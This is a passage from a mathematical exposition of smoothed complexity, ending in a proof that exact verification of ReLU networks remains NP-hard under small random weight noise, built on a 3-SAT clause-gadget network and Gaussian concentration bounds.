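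This precaution proved unnecessary for binary optimisation. In *Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization*, Röglin and Teng (2009) showed that the same problems can be solved in expected polynomial time, which is also the definition of smoothed polynomial time used for verification. They bound the probability that many solutions are close to the best one, which shrinks much faster with $\varepsilon$ than the probability that a single solution is.

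The characterisation covers finding the cheapest route under a time limit and scheduling jobs on one machine to minimise the penalties for missed deadlines. It also covers programs with 0/1 variables and any fixed number of linear constraints, provided noise affects the objective and all the constraints. If the number of constraints can grow, the problem is hard even when the numbers in it are small, and the guarantee fails.

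Röglin and Vöcking (2007), in *Smoothed analysis of integer programming*, extended the theory from 0/1 variables to integer linear programs, where a solution might use five copies of an item. They showed that packing and covering problems have polynomial smoothed complexity if the number of constraints is fixed. Röglin and Teng's expected-time result also extends to variables that take values from a fixed finite set of integers, although their bounds worsen quickly as the set grows.

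### The travelling salesman, where it does not

The other direction of the characterisation turns an algorithm for noisy instances into one for noiseless instances. Suppose the values are whole numbers up to $v_{\max}$, and we divide each by $v_{\max}$. Any two solutions with different totals then differ by at least $1/v_{\max}$. If we add an independent random number between 0 and $1/(n v_{\max})$ to each value, every total rises by less than $1/v_{\max}$, so the optimum of the noisy instance is also an optimum of the original. The noise level $\sigma$ is about $1/(n v_{\max})$, so an algorithm whose time is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$ takes time polynomial in $n$ and $v_{\max}$, which is pseudopolynomial.

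The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and it is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. For such distances pseudopolynomial time is polynomial time, so a smoothed polynomial algorithm would solve an NP-hard problem. Problems that are NP-hard even with small numbers are called strongly NP-hard, and none in this family has polynomial smoothed complexity unless NP = ZPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm solves without error in expected polynomial time. Beier and Vöcking note that the travelling salesman problem might still be easy on average if all distances are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The theorem excludes only a guarantee for every set of distances an adversary could choose.

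By the same argument, a smoothed guarantee has to allow time polynomial in $1/\sigma$, not just in $\log(1/\sigma)$. At $\sigma = 1/(n v_{\max})$, $\log(1/\sigma)$ is roughly the number of digits in $n v_{\max}$, so an algorithm polynomial in $n$ and $\log(1/\sigma)$ would solve knapsack itself in randomised polynomial time, however many digits its numbers have.

Exact verification resembles the travelling salesman problem more than knapsack. Sälzer and Lange proved it NP-hard for networks with only three different weights, so its hardness does not depend on long numbers. The margin of 1/2 in the compressed 3-SAT network also serves the same purpose as the difference of 1 between whole-number totals. But Beier and Vöcking's theorem does not cover verification, because it concerns linear functions of yes-or-no choices, whereas a network's noisy weights act on continuous inputs and their effects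 pass through ReLUs.

### Two noise levels for Nash equilibria

Noise whose standard deviation is one over a polynomial in $n$ mostly preserves the leading digits of a number and randomises the rest. Bläser and Manthey point out that about $\log n$ binary digits survive, so a reduction can keep more information in each number as the instance grows. Constant noise, say $\sigma = 0.01$, leaves the same small number of digits at every instance size. Hardness is much more difficult to prove at constant noise, as two-player games show.

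In such a game, each player has $n$ actions, and two $n \times n$ tables list each player's payoff for every pair of actions. Players can also randomise between actions. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Every finite game has one, so theorists use the class PPAD instead of NP to measure how hard it is to find one. In a typical PPAD problem, we are given one end of a path in an enormous directed graph, where each node has at most one edge in and one edge out, and the task is to find another end. Such an end must exist, but following the path to it could take exponentially many steps.

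In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) disproved Spielman and Teng's conjecture that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game has polynomial smoothed complexity, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Researchers had good reason to expect that noise would help, because the standard algorithm for these games, due to Lemke and Howson, works much like the simplex method, and random games were known to be easy.

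The proof uses $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. If noise moves every payoff by at most $\sigma$, then an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a $2\sigma$-approximate equilibrium of the original, because the payoffs of the current strategy and any alternative can each shift by $\sigma$. Chen and colleagues proved that finding an $n^{-c}$-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant $c > 0$. With $\sigma = n^{-c}/2$, a smoothed polynomial algorithm would find one in polynomial time.

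This argument does not carry over to constant noise. An equilibrium of a game with noise of at most 0.01 is a 0.02-approximate equilibrium of the original game, and those are much easier to find. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds one in roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Chen, Deng and Teng conjectured that equilibria would be easy to compute at constant noise.

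Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) refuted that conjecture too, in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*. They proved that, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, finding an equilibrium stays PPAD-hard under randomised reductions for independent noise of any distribution on the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Rubinstein had earlier ruled out polynomial-time algorithms at constant noise, but only under a stronger assumption, a PPAD version of the exponential time hypothesis.

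Boodaghians and colleagues take a small game that is hard to solve even approximately and replace each action with many identical copies. If both players spread their probability over many copies, the noise averages out but the original payoffs don't, because they are the same for every copy. Adding up the probabilities of each action's copies then gives an approximate equilibrium of the small game that is accurate enough to be PPAD-hard to find. The proof therefore still relies on the earlier hardness of approximation, applied to the small game before the copying.

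The noise may not average out, because an equilibrium of the large game might use only a few actions. If a game's payoffs are all independent random numbers, there is about a 63 per cent chance that it has an equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action. A program can find such an equilibrium by trying every combination of actions, so a game that has one can't be hard to solve.

To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues add a random zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of actions that is unusually good for one player is then unusually bad for the other, who will want to switch. They prove that with high probability every equilibrium of the combined game uses more than $n^{0.96}$ of its $n$ actions, without putting too much weight on a few of them, and that this still holds after the smoothing noise is added. The zero-sum payoffs are larger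 than the smoothing noise, but they also average out when strategies are well spread.

Verification has a more direct route to constant noise, because the margin in Soltanalian's construction grows with the network.

### Learning a network whose weights are noisy

Noise in the weights of a ReLU network can make the hard task of learning the network from examples easier. Awasthi and colleagues showed in 2021 that an efficient algorithm can learn a network with one hidden layer if the inputs are Gaussian and the weight matrix is non-degenerate, which roughly means that no unit's weights are close to a combination of the others'. A little random noise makes any weight matrix non-degenerate with high probability, so these networks are learnable in the smoothed sense.

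Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, proved that noise stops making learning easy at depth 3, which in their terminology means two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output. An adversary chooses the network's parameters, Gaussian noise shifts all of them, and the learner receives random inputs with the noisy network's outputs. The learner must produce a function with small mean squared error on further inputs. Under their assumption, no learner can do this in time polynomial in the problem size, the inverse of the permitted error and the inverse of the noise level.

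The assumption concerns local pseudorandom generators, which stretch $n$ random bits into a much longer string, say $n^3$ bits, with each output bit depending on only a constant number of input bits. Daniely and colleagues assume that for every polynomial output length there is a generator whose output no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell from truly random bits. This is a stronger assumption than NP ⊄ BPP, because if NP were contained in BPP, an algorithm could efficiently test whether any input produces a given string. Considerable evidence supports the assumption, including a concrete candidate generator that has withstood all known attacks.

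The proof uses a learner to break the generator. It turns the string into labelled examples. Each input describes which bits the generator combines, and its label depends on the resulting output bit. If the string came from the generator, a small noisy network produces all the labels, so the learner can predict labels it has not seen. No learner can do this if the string is truly random, so the error on fresh examples shows whether the string came from the generator.

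The reduction tolerates noise because the base network has margins. Some of the network's weights depend on the generator's secret input, so the reduction has to produce correct labels without access to all of the noisy network's weights. Daniely and colleagues build the base network so that, on nearly all inputs, the important units either all receive at most −1 or include one that receives at least 2. They then choose noise so weak that no unit's input moves by more than 1/2. Units that received at most −1 stay off and contribute exactly zero. A unit that received at least 2 still receives at least 3/2, which is enough to force the network's output to zero. In both cases the label does not depend on the unknown weights.

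This noise is inverse-polynomial, and Daniely and colleagues leave open whether hardness holds under stronger noise. They also leave open depth-3 networks with no ReLU on the output and networks with one hidden layer and an output ReLU. For the latter, they do prove hardness under a different input distribution, made by adding noise to random strings of 0s and 1s.

None of this implies that verification is hard. Learning is hard because the learner doesn't have the weights, which an exact verifier is given. Anyone with the weights can predict every label by running the network. But a learner may be wrong on rare inputs as long as its average error is small, while a single violating input anywhere in the box makes a network unsafe.

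### Reductions that survive every small change

Sharma (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Data-Driven Configuration for Integer Programming, Clustering, and Learning Algorithms*, states the margin argument as a general theorem. The theorem concerns algorithm configuration, the task of choosing a solver's settings so that it performs as well as possible on a set of training problems. Sharma's noise is relative, multiplying each chosen coefficient by $1 + \eta$ with an independent random $\eta$, so zeros stay zero.

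Sharma calls a reduction from an NP-hard problem box-robust if the configuration problems it produces keep the same answers under every change with all $|\eta| \le \rho$, where $\rho$ is at least one over a polynomial. Given such a reduction, we can solve the original problem by drawing each $\eta$ uniformly between $-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$ and running a smoothed algorithm on the result. Noise in this range never changes the correct answer. The noise density is $1/\rho$, which is polynomial, so the algorithm has to be fast. If it succeeds with probability at least 2/3, then NP is contained in BPP, and if it never errs and runs in expected polynomial time, NP is contained in ZPP. The theorem also requires that a computer can simulate the noise with polynomially many bits.

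The compressed 3-SAT network with its threshold at $n/2 - 1/2$ has the same property for a small enough box. Gaussian noise is unbounded and occasionally falls outside any box, so a proof for Gaussian noise also has to bound how often this changes the verdict.

In one of Sharma's own applications, the problem stays hard under constant noise. Solvers for integer programs exclude fractional solutions by adding inequalities called cutting planes, which they can build by multiplying the existing constraints by chosen numbers and adding the results. Finding multipliers that work for a whole set of training programs is NP-hard, even when independent noise changes the designated coefficients by up to 1/40 of their size. Errors don't accumulate as the formula grows, because each clause has its own tiny training program.

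Another of Sharma's constructions shows why a margin has to be compared with the size of the numbers. It encodes a formula with $T$ variables in programs with coefficients up to about $1000^T$. It tolerates an error of 1/10 in each coefficient, which is exponentially small relative to the largest one. Under inverse-polynomial relative noise, Sharma gives an expected polynomial-time algorithm for finding the setting that fully solves the most training programs with the cut alone. As in knapsack, the hardness depended on digits that the noise randomises.

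## The noise model and a 3-SAT formula written as a one-layer network

Comparing a margin with noise requires knowing the size of the coefficients. Sharma's programs, for example, have coefficients near $1000^T$. Soltanalian's hard networks have coefficients between −1 and 1, a single hidden layer, and noise of the same strength on every coefficient.

### Noise, rounding and clipping

Let $q$ be any weight or bias of the base network. Soltanalian replaces it with

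$$\tilde q = \mathrm{clip}_{[-2,2]}\Bigl(2^{-B}\,\mathrm{round}\bigl(2^{B}(q + \sigma Z_q)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where each $Z_q$ is an independent standard Gaussian number. The rounding takes the nearest whole number, and the clipping replaces anything above 2 by 2 and anything below −2 by −2. $B$ is the bit complexity of the instance, the length in binary of its longest number. All noisy coefficients therefore lie on a grid with step $2^{-B}$.

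Suppose a weight is 1/3, with $B = 20$ and $\sigma = 2^{-11}$. The weight is then 349,525.33 grid steps, and one standard deviation is 512 steps. If $Z_q = 0.8$, the noise adds 409.6 steps, and the total of 349,934.93 rounds to 349,935. The new weight is $349{,}935/2^{20}$, or about 0.333724.

The Gaussian noise follows the usual practice in smoothed analysis. *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010) motivates it as measurement error in numbers between −1 and 1 that an adversary has fixed. Nobody measures a network's weights, so in verification the noise is better understood as a test of whether the hardness depends on exact values.

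Spielman and Teng scale the noise to the magnitude of the instance, but Soltanalian does not, so an adversary could make the noise negligible by multiplying all the weights by a million. The clipping prevents this, and the hard networks don't need large weights anyway.

Rounding is necessary because a Gaussian number has infinitely many digits, and an exact verifier must receive its network as a finite string. *The condition number of a randomly perturbed matrix* notes that Spielman and Teng assumed continuous noise, and calls smoothed bounds for discrete noise an important and largely open problem. Their analysis of the simplex method uses continuity in several places. Discrete noise is much easier to handle in a hardness proof like Soltanalian's, because rounding moves each coefficient by at most half a grid step, which he can add to the error he already allows for.

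The grid must not be coarser than the noise. If the step were 1/8 and $\sigma$ were 1/2048, a weight of 1/2 would almost always round back to exactly 1/2, and the noise would have no effect. The model therefore requires $2^{-B} \le \sigma$. The numbers needed to encode a formula, such as 1/2 and 2/3, are too short to guarantee this, so Soltanalian adds one hidden unit with an input of its own:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2^{-20}x_0 - 1), \qquad 0 \le x_0 \le 1.$$

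This unit, which he calls the precision guard, receives a number close to −1 and always outputs 0. Its only purpose is to contain a weight long enough to make $B$ at least 20.

Clipping leaves $2^{B+2} + 1$ possible values for each coefficient and keeps every noisy output weight between −2 and 2, so an error in a hidden unit changes the output by at most twice that error. At $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, clipping almost never changes a coefficient, because one that starts between −1 and 1 would have to move by more than 1, or 2,048 standard deviations, to be clipped.

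The box and the threshold stay fixed because they belong to the specification. Bläser and Manthey make the same distinction in their discrete model of binary optimisation, where the coefficients are random but the adversary chooses the threshold and the set of feasible solutions. A noisy threshold would change little here, since the output bias is already noisy and raising it by 0.001 has the same effect on the verdict as lowering the threshold by 0.001.

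The noise also perturbs biases that are zero in the base network, but it does not create new connections between units. Spielman and Teng discuss a related variant, zero-preserving perturbations, which add noise only to nonzero entries. They suggest it to answer the criticism that ordinary Gaussian noise replaces every zero with a small number and so destroys the instance's structure. Noise on absent connections would need a separate analysis.

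### What the theorem states

The noise level is a constant, $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. If some exact verifier has expected running time polynomial in the network size, $B$ and $1/\sigma$ for every base instance with $2^{-B} \le \sigma$, then NP is contained in BPP.

Size is the number of neurons plus the number of nonzero coefficients, and running time is the number of bit operations. The expectation is over the noise and any random choices the verifier makes.

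The conclusion follows even if the verifier is fast only on a narrow class of networks. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the base networks that Soltanalian needs have

- one hidden layer and one output, with every input between 0 and 1,
- at most three incoming weights per hidden unit,
- weights and biases between −1 and 1,
- $4m + 1$ hidden units and at most $14m + 4$ parameters that receive noise,
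- a bit complexity $B$ of at least 20 that grows no faster than $\log m$.

Each restriction strengthens the theorem, because a verifier for general networks also has to handle these.

The fixed noise level strengthens the theorem further. Smoothed polynomial time is a condition on every noise level, but the theorem assumes a fast verifier at only one, $\sigma = 2^{-11}$. At that level $1/\sigma$ is the constant 2,048, so even a verifier with an expected running time of $2^{1/\sigma}$ times a polynomial in the network's size would put NP inside BPP. The theorem therefore rules out even some verifiers that would be too slow to use in practice.

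### Formulas that are far from satisfiable

A margin proportional to the number of clauses requires unsatisfiable formulas in which every assignment makes many clauses false, not just one.

Håstad (2002) proved in *Some optimal inapproximability results* that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable E3SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $7/8 + \varepsilon$ of the clauses. Soltanalian sets $\varepsilon = 1/40$, which gives $7/8 + 1/40 = 9/10$. Each formula in the resulting problem either has an assignment that satisfies every clause or has at least a tenth of its clauses false under every assignment.

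This is a gap problem, so an algorithm for it may give any answer on the formulas in between. Moshkovitz explains in her lecture in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) that a hard gap problem makes approximation hard, because an algorithm that always estimated the largest number of clauses that can be true at once closely enough could tell the two kinds of formula apart.

Håstad's gap comes from probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written in a redundant code so that a randomised checker can test them by reading only a few bits. Håstad's checker reads three bits and accepts if at least one of them matches its target value. Each possible random choice therefore corresponds to a clause with three literals, and the bits of the proof are the variables. If the statement is true, a correct proof passes every check, so its bits satisfy all the clauses. If the statement is false,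 no string of bits passes more than slightly over 7/8 of the checks.

The gap cannot be made much wider. A random assignment makes a clause on three different variables false with probability 1/8, so every formula made of such clauses has an assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 of them. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Håstad's result as tight for this reason. Before Håstad, the best bound on approximating E3SAT was a factor of 80/77, which would correspond to about 96 per cent of the clauses instead of 7/8. A constant gap of that size would also give Soltanalian a margin proportional to $m$, but the margin would be smaller and tolerate less noise.

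*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* uses the same theorem to show that the minimum output of certain deep, very narrow ReLU networks is NP-hard to approximate to within an additive error slightly below $m/16$.

Soltanalian finally makes 64 copies of the formula, each with its own variables. This guarantees at least 64 clauses, which he needs for a probability bound later in the proof. It doesn't change the largest fraction of clauses that can be true at once.

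### Four hidden units per clause

The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, plus the extra input of the precision guard. A literal has the value $x_i$ if it is the variable itself and $1 - x_i$ if it is the negation. For a clause whose literals have the values $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$, Soltanalian uses three literal units and one overflow unit:

$$\begin{aligned}
h_j &= \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\ell_j - \tfrac12\right) &&\text{with output weight } \tfrac23, \quad j = 1, 2, 3,\\
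r &= \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3}{3} - \tfrac13\right) &&\text{with output weight } -1.
\end{aligned}$$

The clause contributes $\tfrac23(h_1 + h_2 + h_3) - r$, and the network's output $g$ is the sum of these contributions over all clauses. The clause "(a or b or not c)", for example, becomes the four units

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(a - \tfrac12\right),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\left(b - \tfrac12\right),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac12 - c\right),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{a + b - c}{3}\right).$$

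The bias of the last unit is zero because the constant 1/3 from the negated literal cancels the −1/3. This bias still counts as a parameter and receives noise.

At an input of 0s and 1s, each true literal adds $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$. The overflow unit subtracts 1/3 for every true literal after the first, so a true clause always contributes the same amount:

| Input | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Contribution |
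|---|---|---|---|
| No true literal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One true literal | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two true literals | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three true literals | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| All inputs at 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

The last row shows how this gadget differs from the OR gadget of Katz and colleagues, which outputs 1 at the midpoint, as it does for a true clause. This gadget's output is lower at the midpoint than for a false clause, so using the midpoint does not help a verifier find a high output.

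Soltanalian's network has separate literal units for every clause. It outputs $-m/6$ at the midpoint and $m/3$ at a satisfying assignment, so the difference, $m/2$, grows with the number of clauses. Sälzer and Lange's compressed network has only one term $|x_i - \tfrac12|$ per variable, however many clauses mention that variable. It outputs 0 at the midpoint and reaches $n/2$ for a satisfiable formula, a difference of only $n/2$. A formula can have far more clauses than variables, and then $n/2$ is small compared with the $m/10$ or more clauses that every assignment leaves false.

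The network has at most $14m + 4$ parameters. Each clause has three literal units, each with one incoming weight, one bias and one output weight, and an overflow unit with up to three incoming weights, one bias and one output weight. This gives at most 14 parameters per clause. The other four are the guard's three parameters and the output bias. Every parameter except these four affects only one clause.

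### Why fractional inputs gain nothing

The table covers only inputs of 0s and 1s, plus the midpoint. A verifier has to check the whole box, so the reduction needs a bound on the output at every fractional input.

Let $x$ be any input in the box, and let $a$ be the result of rounding each coordinate of $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 going to 1. Rounding never lowers any clause's contribution, though the reason depends on whether the clause is true or false at $a$.

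Suppose the clause is false at $a$. Rounding can make a literal false only if its value at $x$ is at most 1/2, so this bound holds for all three literals, and their units output 0 at $x$. The overflow unit can only subtract, so the clause contributes at most 0 at $x$. It contributes exactly 0 at $a$.

Now suppose the clause is true at $a$, where it contributes 1/3. We have to show that it contributes no more than that at $x$. For any literal value $\ell$ between 0 and 1,

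$$\tfrac23\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\ell - \tfrac12\right) \le \tfrac{\ell}{3}.$$

The left side is 0 up to $\ell = 1/2$ and then rises in a straight line to 1/3 at $\ell = 1$, where it meets the right side. Adding the three inequalities shows that the literal units together contribute at most $L = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3)/3$. Subtracting the overflow unit gives

$$\text{contribution} \;\le\; L - \mathrm{ReLU}\left(L - \tfrac13\right) = \min\left\{L, \tfrac13\right\} \le \tfrac13.$$

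Adding up all the clauses gives $g(x) \le g(a)$. If $u(a)$ clauses are false at $a$, then $g(a) = (m - u(a))/3$. The best assignment is the one with the fewest false clauses, and we write $u^*$ for that number. Hence

$$\max_{x} g(x) = \frac{m - u^*}{3}.$$

For example, at the input (0.8, 0.3, 0.6), the literals of the clause "(a or b or not c)" have the values 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, so only the first literal unit is active, and it adds 0.2. The average of the literals is 0.5, so the overflow unit subtracts about 0.167, and the clause contributes about 0.033. Rounding the input to (1, 0, 1) raises the contribution to 1/3. At (0.4, 0.3, 0.6), no literal unit is active and the clause contributes about −0.033. Rounding to (0, 0, 1) makes the clause false and raises its contribution to 0.

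Soltanalian proves the inequality for the whole formula at once. If rounding moves a variable by a distance $\delta$, each literal unit for that variable contributes exactly $(\ell - \delta)/3$. He sums these terms and shows that the total loss from the distances is at least the most that fractional values could gain in the false clauses. The clause-by-clause argument above reaches the same conclusion with less bookkeeping.

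Both arguments depend on restricting the inputs to the box. If an input could be 2, a clause with literal values 2, 0 and 0 would contribute $1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, twice the proper maximum. Wurm avoids this problem with a second hidden layer. His first layer converts each literal into a number that stays between 0 and 1 for every real input, and his second does the same for each clause. The output counts the true clauses, and rounding never lowers it, even outside the box.

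For the cut network with all edge weights equal to 1, Soltanalian gives an even shorter rounding argument. The output is a sum of terms $|x_i - x_j|$, so it is convex in each input when the others are fixed. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so each input in turn can move to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. This argument doesn't work for the clause network, because the overflow units have negative output weights and can make the function non-convex.

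Soltanalian also tested the formula for the maximum on 18 random E3SAT formulas with four to seven variables and 18 to 47 clauses. He found $u^*$ by trying every assignment, then separately maximised the outputs of the corresponding networks, which had 72 to 188 ReLUs, with a mixed-integer solver. The solver's maximum never differed from the predicted maximum by more than about $7 \times 10^{-15}$, which is the size of a floating-point error. The proof doesn't depend on this test, but the test would probably have revealed an error in a weight or a sign.

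### Eight clauses on three variables

The smallest useful example has three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of negating the variables, from "(a or b or c)" to "(not a or not b or not c)". Every assignment makes exactly one clause false. For example, setting all three variables to false makes only "(a or b or c)" false. So $u^* = 1$, and the network's maximum is $(8 - 1)/3 = 7/3$.

We can confirm this at the input (0, 0, 0). One clause has three true literals there, three clauses have two, three have one and one has none. That makes 12 true literals, which add $12/3 = 4$. The overflow units subtract 2/3 for the clause with three true literals and 1/3 for each of the three clauses with two, or 5/3 in total. The output is $4 - 5/3 = 7/3$. At the midpoint, the network outputs $8 \times (-1/6) = -4/3$.

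To get a satisfiable formula of the same size, Soltanalian replaces "(a or b or c)" with a copy of one of the other clauses. Setting all variables to false then makes all eight clauses true, and the maximum is 8/3. Both networks have 32 hidden units and 112 parameters, not counting the output bias.

A threshold of 5/2 is halfway between the two maxima, with a margin of 1/6 on each side. If we take $k$ copies of either formula on separate variables, the maxima become $7k/3$ and $8k/3$, and a threshold of $5k/2$ has a margin of $k/6$. This margin grows at the same rate as the number of parameters because every copy contains a false clause of its own.

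### The threshold and the margin

For Håstad's formulas, the maximum is $m/3$ if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise, at least $m/10$ clauses are false under every assignment, and the maximum is at most $(m - m/10)/3$. In sixtieths of $m$, these bounds are $20m/60$ and $18m/60$, so Soltanalian sets the threshold halfway between them:

$$\tau = \frac{19m}{60}, \qquad \text{margin} \ge \frac{m}{60} \text{ on either side.}$$

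A satisfiable formula therefore becomes an unsafe network, and any satisfying assignment is a violating input. A formula that is far from satisfiable becomes a safe network. With 6,000 clauses, the threshold $\tau$ is 1,900. The network's maximum output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 if it is far from satisfiable. Both maxima differ from $\tau$ by at least 100, so it makes no difference that "safe" allows the output to equal $\tau$.

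The maximum depends only on $u^*$, so the construction would still work if the satisfiable formulas were replaced by ones in which some assignment makes 99 per cent of the clauses true, with a slightly lower threshold and a narrower margin. Håstad has a simpler proof for formulas that are only almost satisfiable, and calls the proof for fully satisfiable ones "rather complicated". MAX-CUT, which the cut network encodes, also has a gap without perfect satisfiability.

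With 6,000 clauses, the network has up to 84,004 noisy parameters and a margin of at least 100, or about 1/840 per parameter. The margin per parameter stays almost the same for larger formulas. At $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, the average size of the noise in one parameter is about 1/2,570, roughly a third of the margin per parameter. However, an error in a hidden weight can count up to twice in the bound on the output.

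## Why the verdict survives the noise

Soltanalian bounds how much the noise in each parameter can change the output, adds up these bounds, and shows that the total almost never reaches the margin. Comparing the noise in one parameter with the margin per parameter would ignore how strongly each parameter affects the output.

### How far one error can move the output

Take one hidden unit with output weight $a$, and let $z$ be the number it receives at some input $x$ in the box. Noise changes $a$ to $\tilde a$ and $z$ to $\tilde z$. The unit's contribution to the output then changes by

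$$\tilde a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde z) - a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tilde a\,\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\bigr) + (\tilde a - a)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

The first term on the right comes from errors in the unit's incoming weights and bias, and the second from the error in its output weight.

ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the bracket in the first term is no larger than the change in $z$. Since every input lies between 0 and 1, an error $\Delta$ in an incoming weight or in the bias changes $z$ by at most $|\Delta|$. Clipping keeps $\tilde a$ between −2 and 2, so the output moves by at most $2|\Delta|$. Soltanalian calls this factor of 2 the parameter's influence.

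The influence of an output weight is the largest value its unit can produce in the base network. A literal unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell - \tfrac12)$ for a literal value $\ell$ of at most 1, so it outputs at most 1/2. An overflow unit subtracts 1/3 from an average of at most 1, so it outputs at most 2/3. The output bias has influence 1 because its error is added directly to the output.

Adding these bounds over all parameters gives the weighted sensitivity lemma. If parameter $q$ has influence $c_q$ and noise shifts it by $\Delta_q$, then

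$$\sup_{x}\,\bigl|\tilde g(x) - g(x)\bigr| \;\le\; W = \sum_q c_q\,|\Delta_q|,$$

where $\tilde g$ is the noisy network and the supremum covers the whole box.

For example, the literal unit for "not c" has incoming weight −1, bias 1/2 and output weight 2/3. If noise changes these to −1.0006, 0.5003 and 0.6671, the unit's contribution at $c = 0$ rises from 0.3333 to 0.3338, a change of about 0.0004. The lemma allows for $2 \times 0.0006 + 2 \times 0.0003 + \tfrac12 \times 0.0004$, or about 0.002. Part of the difference comes from the weight error, which the lemma counts in full even though it has no effect at $c = 0$.

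The lemma holds regardless of which units are active. This matters because noise can change the clause network's activation pattern in many places at once. When an assignment makes exactly one literal of a clause true, the overflow unit receives exactly zero, so even the slightest noise can switch it on. About half of these units do switch on, but each outputs a number no larger than the error that activated it, and the lemma already accounts for that error.

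If $W$ is smaller than the margin $\Gamma$, the verdict cannot change, and for a satisfiable formula any satisfying assignment remains a violating input.

### Adding up the influences

Each clause has fourteen parameters. Below, $C$ is the sum of all the influences and $D^2$ is the sum of their squares.

| Parameters of one clause | Number | Influence | Added to $C$ | Added to $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
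| Incoming weights and biases of the literal units | 6 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Output weights of the literal units | 3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| Incoming weights and bias of the overflow unit | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Output weight of the overflow unit | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| All | 14 | | 133/6 ≈ 22.2 | 1483/36 ≈ 41.2 |

The precision guard, the extra unit that forces a fine rounding grid, adds 4 to $C$ and 8 to $D^2$ through its incoming weight and bias. Its output weight adds nothing because the guard always outputs zero in the base network. The output bias adds 1 to each total. These few extra units are negligible once there are at least 64 clauses, and Soltanalian rounds the totals up to

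$$C \le 23m, \qquad D^2 \le 43m.$$

The lemma overestimates the largest influences the most. An error in a hidden unit is multiplied by an output weight of about 2/3 or −1, but the lemma uses 2, the largest magnitude that clipping allows. With the actual output weights, the sum per clause would fall from 22.2 to about 10.2. Using 2 keeps the bound a plain sum with one term per parameter. Otherwise it would also contain products of two errors, one in the hidden unit and one in its output weight.

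### Why the total stays close to its average

The absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, so $W$ averages about $0.8\,\sigma C$, ignoring rounding. For 6,000 clauses at $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, this is about 52, which is below the margin of at least 100.

$W$ might still exceed the margin often, even though its average is below it. The average alone implies only that $W$ reaches 100 at most 52 per cent of the time. Soltanalian also needs to know how far $W$ can stray from its average, and the standard tool for this is Gaussian concentration.

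A function $F$ of several numbers is $L$-Lipschitz if moving the list of numbers by a distance $d$ changes $F$ by at most $Ld$. *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) describes the principle in words: a Lipschitz function of independent standard Gaussian numbers stays near its mean, with a standard deviation of the order of $L$. How many numbers the function depends on makes no difference. The version that the proof needs appears in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022): for every $t \ge 0$,

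$$\Pr\bigl[F(Z) \ge \mathbb{E}F(Z) + t\bigr] \;\le\; e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

Soltanalian applies this to $F(Z) = \sum_q c_q |Z_q|$, which is $D$-Lipschitz by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For 6,000 clauses, $D$ is about 497, so the noisy part of $W$ has a standard deviation of at most $497/2048$, or about 0.24. The total error is therefore nearly always between 51 and 53, and the verdict can change only if the error reaches 100.

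The total error behaves like the sum of many dice rolls. One roll can land far from the average, but the sum of ten thousand rolls rarely strays from its average by more than a few per cent. In the clause network, the average total error and the margin both grow in proportion to $m$, while the spread of the total error grows only in proportion to $\sqrt m$. The gap between the average error and the margin therefore grows relative to the spread.

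### The transfer theorem and its constants

Rounding adds at most half a grid step to each error, so with $h = 2^{-B}$ for the grid step,

$$W \;\le\; \sigma \sum_q c_q |Z_q| + \frac{h}{2}\,C.$$

Clipping never moves a noisy parameter further from its base value, because every base value lies between −1 and 1, inside the clipping interval from −2 to 2.

Combining this inequality with Gaussian concentration gives a transfer theorem, which turns a reduction with a wide enough margin into one that tolerates noise. Let

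$$t = \frac{\Gamma}{\sigma} - \frac{h}{2\sigma}\,C - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;C.$$

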